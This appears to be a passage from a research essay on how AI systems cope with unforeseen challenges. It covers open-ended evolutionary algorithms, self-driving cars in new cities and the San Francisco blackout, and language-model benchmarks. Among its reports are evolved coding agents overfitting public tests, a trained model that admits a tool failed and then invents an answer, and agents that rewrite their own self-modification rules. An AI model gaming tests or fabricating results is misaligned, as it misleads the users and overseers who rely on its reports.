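Lehman and colleagues suggest extending SMERL by repeatedly discarding policies that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. The extended method would filter policies continually instead of choosing once, but it would still depend on those people or models to think of the test cases.

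### Evolving problems along with their solvers

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that creates its own test cases, which in the paper's experiments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The algorithm starts with flat ground and an untrained network. It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, and trains a separate walker on each. From time to time, it also tries walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

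A score of 230 counts as solving a course. POET can create variations of a course once its walker reaches 200. It accepts a new course only if the first walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are far too hard or too easy. Among the rest, POET gives priority to those least like earlier courses.

POET solved courses that direct training could not. Wang and colleagues took five of its hard courses and trained new walkers from scratch on each. Their best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. POET's walkers had practised on easier or different courses first, and nobody had to work out which ones would be useful.

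But POET can vary only the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. However long it runs, no course will contain water or a second walker. When the list of courses is full, POET removes the oldest, so unlike in evolution, a walker gets no credit for having lasted a long time. *Enhanced POET*, a follow-up from 2020, says that the original "still grapples" with balancing creativity and optimization. Lehman and colleagues, two of whom helped create POET, think such methods have improved generalization only in limited ways, and not to new kinds of challenge.

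### Language models that propose the changes

Random changes usually break a computer program. A language model can suggest changes that are more likely to work, because it has learned from a great deal of code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model in this way. A person supplies a task, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The language model then rewrites some of the better programs, and the best results become the next parents, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve maintains some variety with either a MAP-Elites grid or separate "islands" of programs. The evaluator stays the same throughout, so this variety only helps solve a problem that someone has already specified.

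*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwinian version replaces the proof with tests on coding benchmarks. It keeps an archive of past agents, since a mediocre agent may have a good descendant. However, the agents can't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

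Later systems relax some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a measure based on clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. This resembles the selection among whole lineages that can make bacteria more evolvable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. That removes one fixed assumption, but someone still chooses the tests that determine which edits are kept.

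*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that itself changes. Its setting is the game Core War, in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The game's language, Redcode, is rare in training data, and warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average.

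In the first experiment, MAP-Elites evolved a specialist against each human-written warrior. Together, these specialists could beat or tie with 96% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 28%. In a second experiment, the algorithm ran in rounds, and each new warrior had to fight the champions of all earlier rounds. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied with a growing share of human-written opponents they had never faced, and one champion beat 80% of them. Replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell made the results worse, so variety within each round also helped.

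This is the clearest evidence so far that a changing series of challenges can produce more general solutions than a fixed one. But the rounds also made the champions of 96 separate runs behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak, but it means that filtering for general ability can reduce variety that may be needed later.

| System | Who sets the filter | Final test |
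|---|---|---|
| Damaged robot | Designers choose speed as the measure | Injuries that were absent from the simulation but chosen by researchers |
| SMERL | Researchers choose the task's reward | Obstacles, pushes and motor failures chosen by researchers |
| POET | Designers choose the score limits and obstacle types, and the algorithm makes the courses | New combinations of the same obstacle types |
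| AlphaEvolve | The user writes the evaluator | The problem the user specified |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Designers choose the coding benchmarks | More coding tasks |
| Digital Red Queen | Earlier champions, under a fixed scoring rule | Unfamiliar human-written opponents in the same game |

None of these systems faced a kind of challenge that its researchers hadn't thought of. Researchers can hardly plan such a challenge themselves, but they could come closer by freezing a system and then asking outsiders to devise the test. The human-written warriors are a partial example, because the people who wrote them knew nothing about the evolved warriors.

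### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable things without a fixed end point. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this precise with an observer who tries to predict what the process will produce. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The process is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is an even later *T*′ with

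$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if, whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In an open-ended system, any given item becomes easier to predict the longer the observer watches, but whenever the observer stops watching, there is always a less predictable item further ahead. A television showing static is not open-ended, because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. A television that jumps between unrelated channels isn't either, because watching earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

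The definition depends on the observer and the period. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned many tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It kept surprising human observers for about a month of training, then levelled off because the range of tasks and the size of its network were limited.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much an agent needs to know to earn its reward. For a bandit problem with unknown properties θ and a chosen action *A*, they define the "bit-equivalent" of an average reward ρ as

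$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

The bit-equivalent of a reward ρ is the smallest amount of information about the environment that the choice of action must reflect to earn ρ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grows in proportion to time. A bandit with ten arms is not open-ended, because identifying one arm out of ten takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and no further information can improve the choice.

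Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that does qualify. The agent can include any finite number of features from an endless list. Each feature adds an unknown amount to the reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of the features are worth including, so investigating one more feature gains the agent about 0.08 points per round on average. The agent never runs out of features to investigate.

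In this environment, the agent knows from the start what kinds of features exist and how their values are distributed, so it can keep learning forever without meeting an unknown unknown. Neither definition requires anything to survive a surprise. An open-ended process could supply a filter with new challenges, but researchers would need a separate test of whether the survivors were robust.

### Competing language models on dated text

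Human history provides challenges that no algorithm designer invented. Lehman and colleagues propose ordering pretraining data by creation date and letting language models compete as they train on it. They hope this would make models more robust to culturally new tasks, but they don't give a detailed design.

One possible design uses 16 models and web text from 2013 to 2024, divided into 24 half-years. For each half-year, the developers would do the following:

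1. Train every model briefly on a small sample of the new text, then measure its loss on the rest. A model can do well here either by generalizing from the past or by learning quickly from the sample.
2. Discard four models. To preserve variety, compare each model mainly with others of a similar design.
3. Replace them with altered copies of the survivors. The alterations should affect how a model learns, such as its learning rate, the share of old text it replays or the way it stores memories.
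4. Train all 16 models on the whole half-year and move on.

The test has to come before the main training, or the models would already have been trained on the answers. The copies need to differ in how they learn. If they differed only in what they had already learned, the filter would favour whichever copy happened to have been trained on the right subject, and that advantage might disappear in the next period. Average loss is a weak measure because most text in any half-year is about familiar things. Developers could give more weight to words, tools and tasks that first appear in that period.

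Training many models this way would take a lot of compute. Li and colleagues, who updated a model month by month, used 440 billion tokens, including 110 billion before the updates began. If 16 models shared that first stage and were then updated separately, they would need 110 + 16 × 330 = 5,390 billion tokens, or about 12 times as many. Sharing the first stage saves compute but makes the models more alike. Training them entirely separately would take 16 times the compute of a single run. With only the compute of that single run, each of the 16 models could have about a quarter of the parameters and train on about a quarter of the text.

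The survivors might also be lucky. If the developers discarded four models at random each round, a given model would have a 0.1% chance of lasting through all 24 rounds, but 16 models would still be left at the end because copies replace the discarded ones. The developers would have to repeat the experiment with random discards and compare the two groups on later text, which doubles the work again.

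A more basic weakness is that the developers already know what happened between 2013 and 2024. They would choose the test and the permitted alterations knowing about the pandemic and the spread of chatbots. If the first attempt gave poor results, they would adjust the procedure and run it again, and after several attempts they would have fitted it to those particular years. Holding back the last few years prevents the models from training on them, but the developers still know what happened. Only text written after they freeze the procedure is new to both the models and the developers, so they would have to wait a year to test on a year of new text.

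Older text would provide more periods, but there is much less of it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish text from before 1918. Its creators checked the collection for later material, then separately tested the models trained on it, because checking the text doesn't establish what a model has learned. In a competition, later material in the training text could let a model pass a test from memory.

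The two halves of the proposal already exist separately. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* starts with text up to December 1999 and continues training on later text in date order, but has no rival models to discard. Population-based training, which Lehman and colleagues consider a promising step, trains several models at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, usually on a task that doesn't change. The date-ordered models' validation loss fell significantly when the developers added web pages from Common Crawl, starting with the year 2013, so a filter that used such data could mistake a new source of text for a change in the world.

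### When the models are too similar

A filter can achieve little if all the candidates pass or fail together. If 50 lineages each have a 5% chance of surviving a disaster, the chance that at least one survives is 92%, assuming they survive or die independently. If 50 models with the same individual chance of success fall into five independent families whose members always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Different company names and chat styles don't make models independent if they learned from nearly the same text in nearly the same way.

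Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, cite several studies which found that large models produce broadly similar outputs. They measure the variety of a group of models with a formula from ecology. If model *m* has a share *w*ₘ of the total, the effective number of models is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_m w_m\ln w_m\Big)$$

Ten models with equal shares have an effective number of ten. If one model has 90% and the other nine split the rest equally, the effective number is 1.7. Even this can overstate the diversity, because the formula counts two nearly identical models as fully distinct.

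In one experiment, researchers divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, the models generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and used to train them again. They repeated this ten times. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten. Groups of 16 started badly because each model had so little data, but they improved over time. The advantage of variety grew with larger models and more data.

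So variety can hurt at first and help later, as bet-hedging does in plants. However, the problem in this experiment was errors in the models' own output, not new events, and the researchers never discarded any models. The experiment therefore supports keeping different models, but it doesn't test a filter.

### When the score never changes

A population can also improve its score without getting better at the task. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems that, like AlphaEvolve, use language models to evolve programs. For programming-contest problems, they took the programs that had set new records on the public tests and rescored them on private ones. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another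 lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

The runs also produced less new code than their length suggests. About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The systems most often changed a number, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. The best program was typically only four to six steps from the starting program, so most of the search went into branches that did not lead to it. Such branches are normal in evolution too, but these systems also kept returning to the same ideas.

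Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, including Lehman, apply a similar criticism to AI research as a whole in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026). They argue that the field now selects ideas mainly by benchmarks, which removes ideas whose value would appear only later. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, for example, support vector machines looked better than neural networks on benchmarks, and many researchers moved away from neural networks. Graphics processors, developed for drawing images, later helped make neural networks practical. They recommend keeping benchmarks but adding other forms of evaluation, longer funding and places to publish work that doesn't fit existing comparisons.

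These examples show that a benchmark can undervalue a good idea, but not how many unpromising ideas a field should support to save one good one, because the paper's examples all eventually succeeded. It is similarly hard to judge how often invading species fail, because many failures are missing from the records. Neural networks also survived their unpopular years, so the field's filter was less strict than it could have been.

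### Filtering by real failures

Using real failures would avoid the problem of a fixed score, but observing them can take many trials and cause serious harm. The six-legged robot could safely run eight trials because a bad gait only made it slow. For a mushroom app, failures are rare and possibly fatal. If a version gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses, a company needs about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testing 16 such versions would take 480,000 uses and produce about 48 dangerous answers.

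Simulated failures are harmless, but someone has to decide what the simulator can contain, so simulation has the same limits as POET's obstacle courses. A safer way to use real events is to run new versions on users' photographs but show users only the current version's answer, or none at all. Specialists would later identify the mushrooms. If a new fungus arrived in imported timber, the company could discard the versions that had classified it as edible without anyone having eaten it. The company would have to store the photographs and pay for enough identifications to include the rare cases.

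Silent testing suits an app that identifies mushrooms from photographs, because its answers don't affect which mushroom is in the photograph. It is less useful for a robot or a car, because the version being tested never takes control, so the test can't reveal the effects of its actions. If the silent version would have braked two seconds earlier, the recording can't show what the driver behind would have done.

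## Self-driving cars in new cities and in a blackout

Silent testing can't show how a car copes with unfamiliar roads, so a company has to let the car drive on them, usually with a person ready to take over. In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues doubted that a policy trained only in the United States could drive in Britain without new data. The British company Wayve has since run such road tests on a large scale.

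### From London to 500 cities

Wayve went in the opposite direction, from Britain to the United States, and did collect new data, training its system on 500 hours of American driving gathered over eight weeks, according to James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*. The system learned American road signs, right turns on red and left turns across oncoming traffic, and was soon "approaching" its British performance. In Germany, early results were three times as good as the first American ones. Wayve credits the variety of its training data, but the system had already practised driving on the right, the most obvious difference from Britain, in the United States.

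Later in 2025, Wayve took a single model to more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without tuning it for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first 90 cities. The cars drove there for over 10,000 hours under human supervision, on roads from Alpine hairpin bends to the back streets of Yokohama. About 13 of those cities were completely new to the model.

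Wayve (2026) reported in a February 2026 press release that, across all 500 cities, it had no earlier local data for 219, less than 10 kilometres for 260 and less than 100 kilometres for a further 81. Wayve calls all of these drives zero-shot because it did no city-specific tuning beforehand, but only those in the 219 cities meet the stricter definition of no local training data. The distinction matters little for most of the other cities, since 10 kilometres is perhaps half an hour of city driving.

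The breadth of the model's training data matters much more. The data came from over 70 countries and included recordings by Wayve's own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, whereas Lehman and colleagues asked about a model trained in only one country. Wayve applied anticipate-and-train to a very broad collection of situations. The drives are a success for that strategy, and a carmaker has no reason to care that the test was easier than the one in the paper. They also make the driving example look dated as a warning about new places, because a company can usually get data from many countries.

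Wayve could run the original test by training one model on its American data alone and another on everything except its British data. It would then test both on the same London routes and count how often the supervisor had to take over. The difference would show how much the model gains from training on left-hand traffic and narrow streets outside Britain. All the figures come from Wayve, whose written accounts of the 500 cities give places and hours but not the number of takeovers. The first 90 cities involved 10,000 hours of driving, which would mean 10,000 takeovers at a rate of one an hour but only ten at a rate of one every 1,000 hours.

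London has had a paid service since 3 September 2026, when Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars. Transport for London approved up to 15 of them for a one-year trial, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. Every car has a licensed driver in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the law requires one because the companies licensed the cars as private hire vehicles. Britain has had a permit scheme for trials without a driver since May, but by early September no operator in London had completed the first stage. The London service therefore provides no evidence yet on whether the system needs a driver.

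### The San Francisco blackout

A new city mostly contains familiar kinds of things in new arrangements. Lehman and colleagues also mention the next power outage as an example of what an open world produces. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city.

Waymo had planned for traffic lights that stop working. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The employee gives advice but doesn't steer the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

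Most of this worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) January filing to the state regulator with the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Traffic lights start to fail, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing at them |
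| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is in the way of other crews |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
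| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stalled robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so dividing the number of stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

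The emergency hotline was also short-staffed. Dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

### When every car asks at once

A simple calculation shows how a check that works well for one car can stop hundreds. All the numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to say how many remote employees it has per car. Suppose there are 20 employees who each take one minute to answer a request, and each car in the blackout drives for 20 minutes between requests. With 40 cars, about two requests arrive per minute, so an employee is almost always free.

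With 800 cars, all 20 employees are constantly busy and answer 20 requests per minute. Each car therefore gets an answer only once every 800/20 = 40 minutes. It spends 20 of those minutes driving and one being helped, so it must spend the other 19 waiting. In general, if *N* cars share *c* employees who take *s* minutes per answer, and each car drives for *D* minutes between requests, the average wait once everyone is busy is

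$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - D - s$$

| Situation | Cars | Minutes of driving between requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small outage | 40 | 20 | Almost none |
| Larger outage | 400 | 20 | Less than a minute |
| Very large outage | 800 | 20 | 19 minutes |
| Very large outage, with cars blocking each other | 800 | 10 | 29 minutes |
| Very large outage, with few confirmations needed | 800 | 200 | Almost none |

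The wait is negligible up to about 400 cars and then climbs quickly. In the third row, half the fleet is stopped at any moment, even though every car follows the same sensible rule as in the first row. The fourth row adds the effect of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which Smith noticed in pictures from that evening and describes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A blocked car may also need help, so delays create more requests. Smith doesn't know how Waymo manages its queue but suspects that managing it poorly could make the delays spiral.

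This fits Waymo's explanation. The company introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was young, and they worked during smaller outages. It had prepared for a car reaching a dark signal, but not for hundreds doing so at once. Testing one car at one intersection and resetting everything afterward, as simulators do between training episodes, would not reveal the problem.

Whether the surge was an unknown unknown is less clear. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants. There had also been a small warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response. The surge was an unknown unknown only if Waymo's engineers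 never thought of it. They may instead have thought of it and underestimated it, and the public record doesn't settle which happened. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

### Many copies of one driver

The blackout is a good example of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Suppose each of 800 cars is stuck 1% of the time. If the cars get stuck independently, about eight are stuck at any moment, and rarely more than 20. If a shared cause makes them all get stuck together, usually none are stuck, but 1% of the time all 800 are. The average is eight either way, so a company that tracks only the average would not notice the difference. The city would, because its tow trucks can handle eight stuck cars but not 800.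 Lenders similarly overlooked the risk that many risky mortgages would default together before 2007.

San Francisco fell between these extremes, since many cars kept moving. Besides software, the cars shared one group of remote employees, and the people fetching them had to use the same congested streets. Giving half the fleet a different driving policy would therefore have helped only if those cars needed fewer confirmations or had separate support. One large advantage of a fleet of identical cars is that a single update can correct all of them.

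### Did the fix hold?

Waymo made two main changes within weeks. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so cars there need fewer confirmations. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

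The update, shown in the last row of the queue table, should work in another blackout. But it removes a check that Waymo had added for safety, so its value depends on how often the employees' answers had prevented mistakes. News reports from 2026 do not describe another San Francisco blackout of this size, so the update has probably not been tested under comparable conditions.

Dozens of Waymo cars also got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge after fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Knowing about power cuts didn't help in this case. A larger reserve of charge, like an aircraft's spare fuel, would have helped regardless of what caused the jam.

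On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars stalled on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. This time the company had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Reducing the fleet was a more general precaution than the blackout update because it limited how many cars could fail together, but it did not keep the remaining cars off flooded streets.

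Waymo has also repeatedly tried and failed to fix a problem it knew about. California banned its cars from freeways on 11 November, after three of them entered the same construction closure. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective action. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then took its cars off freeways in every market, including those outside California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

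Later that month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Police had directed traffic by hand during the blackout eleven months earlier. The blackout update gave cars more information about dark signals, but an officer's gestures override the four-way-stop rule, so the update addressed only part of what happened that night.

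### The missing human drivers

These incidents establish particular weaknesses even without a control group. For example, a car that waits for an answer will block the road when no answer comes. But Lehman and colleagues use human drivers as their example of robustness, and the blackout doesn't show that people coped better than the cars did.

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. Traffic was also far worse than a week earlier, and the agency says it can't easily use its records to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the outage itself. Emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the large majority did not involve self-driving cars. The count could be too low because city staff were too busy to record everything, or too high because people may be more likely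 to report an empty robotaxi than a human driver who hesitates at a crossing.

Robotaxis and human drivers may also fail in different ways. A cautious robotaxi that stops causes delay, which can be deadly if it blocks an ambulance, while an impatient person who drives through an intersection where the traffic lights are out may cause a crash. Neither filing includes a comparison of crash rates, so it is unclear whether the robotaxis' stops prevented collisions or only added another problem.

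A fair comparison would use recordings from the same intersections during the same hours and count blockages, delays and collisions per 1,000 crossings for both kinds of driver. Treating each crossing separately would miss part of the harm, because ten stalled cars cause only small delays when spread across a city but can close a street when they are all on it. Researchers would therefore also have to compare how often vehicles of each kind got stuck together.

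## Tests of language models on unfamiliar tasks

Nobody planned the San Francisco blackout as a test, so developers could not prepare their cars for that evening. Researchers who want to know how language models handle the unforeseen usually have to write a test, and they have already thought of everything they put in it. Once the test is published, developers can also train for it, either deliberately or because the questions end up in a web crawl. Models trained only on old text avoid this second problem, but they are small.

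Keeping test puzzles secret only partly prevents developers from tailoring their systems to a test. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organizers report the best scores only on unpublished puzzles, to reduce overfitting and leaks. But developers still know what kind of puzzle to expect, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to the specific logic of ARC.

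### Three attempts at a test

Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, propose games whose rules change without warning. The rook might start to move like a bishop halfway through a chess game, or a backgammon player might have to switch to playing draughts with the remaining pieces. In their definition, the transition function, the rewards and the sets of actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. A Markov decision process normally keeps these fixed.

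The paper outlines a benchmark but reports no results, and the benchmark is much narrower than the definition. An agent trains on ordinary chess, then plays "near" variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, and finally takes a "far" test in poker and backgammon. It gets perhaps five to ten demonstration games and no simulator for searching ahead. The rules change only between games. Because the paper names the far games, a developer could train on them, and language models already learn the rules of both in pretraining.

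Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, wrote 79 questions for which models have little reliable evidence, plus 50 control questions. The 79 cover one-off forecasts, invented scenarios, open-ended dilemmas and strategic situations. An example of such a dilemma is how to allocate a single ventilator between two patients in the most defensible way. Bogdan designed the benchmark so that the 79 questions and the controls would not differ in difficulty or in leakage into training data.

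Seven models answered 45 of the items with five amounts of written reasoning, from none to unlimited, five times each. On the Knightian questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable open models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

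Bogdan's explanation is that a reasoner who can't tell good evidence from bad does better to stop early. Suppose one consideration points to the right answer 80% of the time, and four others are no better than coin tosses. Taking a majority vote of all five, instead of following only the good one, lowers accuracy from 80% to 61%. If this happens in language models, it supports Lehman and colleagues' doubt that more reasoning will solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

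Measuring accuracy requires a standard for a good answer. A one-off forecast can eventually be checked against the result, but somebody has to decide the correct answer to the ventilator question, and a developer could then train models to give that answer. Each question also describes its situation fully, so the study is a better test of how models handle unreliable evidence than of how they handle outcomes nobody has thought of.

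Safety tests are rarely designed to find unforeseen problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks into Rumsfeld's categories. They classed 170 as tests for known knowns, such as fixed prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, and 33 as tests for known unknowns. Five covered "unknown knowns", here meaning problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore. Only two addressed unknown unknowns. One used a language model to write new tests, and the other let many models interact and watched for behaviour such as herding.

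Some of the imbalance in the count is unavoidable, because a new failure becomes a known known once someone writes a test for it. At most, a benchmark can include a procedure for finding new failures, as those two do. Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify the risks they leave out, a shortcoming that is easier to fix.

### Familiar tools that change

A familiar tool that works differently from before is a mild kind of novelty. Language models use tools by calling other programs, such as a map search or a calculator. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,050 simple tasks, mostly looking up places and doing calculations. One version learned by supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked examples) and the other by reinforcement learning. Both did almost perfectly as long as the tools stayed the same.

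The researchers then changed the tools in ways not seen in training. They replaced some names with random labels such as "Tool_2A3D", so the model had to rely on the description. They altered what some tools did, for example making one multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The most drastic change reversed the order of two steps, so that the model needed the result of tool B before it could use tool A. The documentation gave the new order, but both versions of the model often followed the old one.

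The version trained with reinforcement learning did better than the fine-tuned version when names were new and rules were altered, but both struggled to give up when a necessary tool failed permanently. The fine-tuned version usually treated the error message as a normal result. The reinforcement learning version typically acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that assumed every problem had a solution.

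They then added disturbances to the fine-tuning examples. The table's first three columns show the change, in percentage points, from accuracy with unchanged tools. The last column shows the share of impossible tasks that the model correctly refused.

| Training | Familiar tool name, use now forbidden | Message redirects to another tool | Order of steps reversed | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
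| None beyond the original model | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With unsolvable tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With reworded tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The last row shows anticipate-and-train succeeding, but the three rows above it show its weakness. Training on unsolvable tasks taught the model to refuse them almost every time, yet its accuracy fell by 36.5 points when a message redirected it to another tool. Training on unexpected feedback nearly fixed the problem with redirections but barely changed how often the model refused. Developers who anticipated only one of these disturbances would have left most of the other problems in place.

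Rewording the tools is an exception, because it also helped when the order of steps was reversed. It probably forced the model to read the tools' descriptions instead of relying on their names, a habit that is useful for many changes nobody has listed. The experiment used one small model from 2024, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current systems.

### Games without instructions

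ARC-AGI-3, the current version of ARC, is much further from ordinary training data. Each task is a small video game with no explanation. At every step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

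The organizers first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, they took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the median for that level.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best verified score for a frontier model was 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

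Part of this jump came from the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's improvement to keeping the model's reasoning between moves and compacting long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened and use it to plan. They scored 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights, though they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

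The organizers now publish scores for a standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and for a "provider adapter", which also preserves its hidden reasoning. The table combines these scores with those Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
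| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as it learned, the model recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards. It then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. With the provider adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

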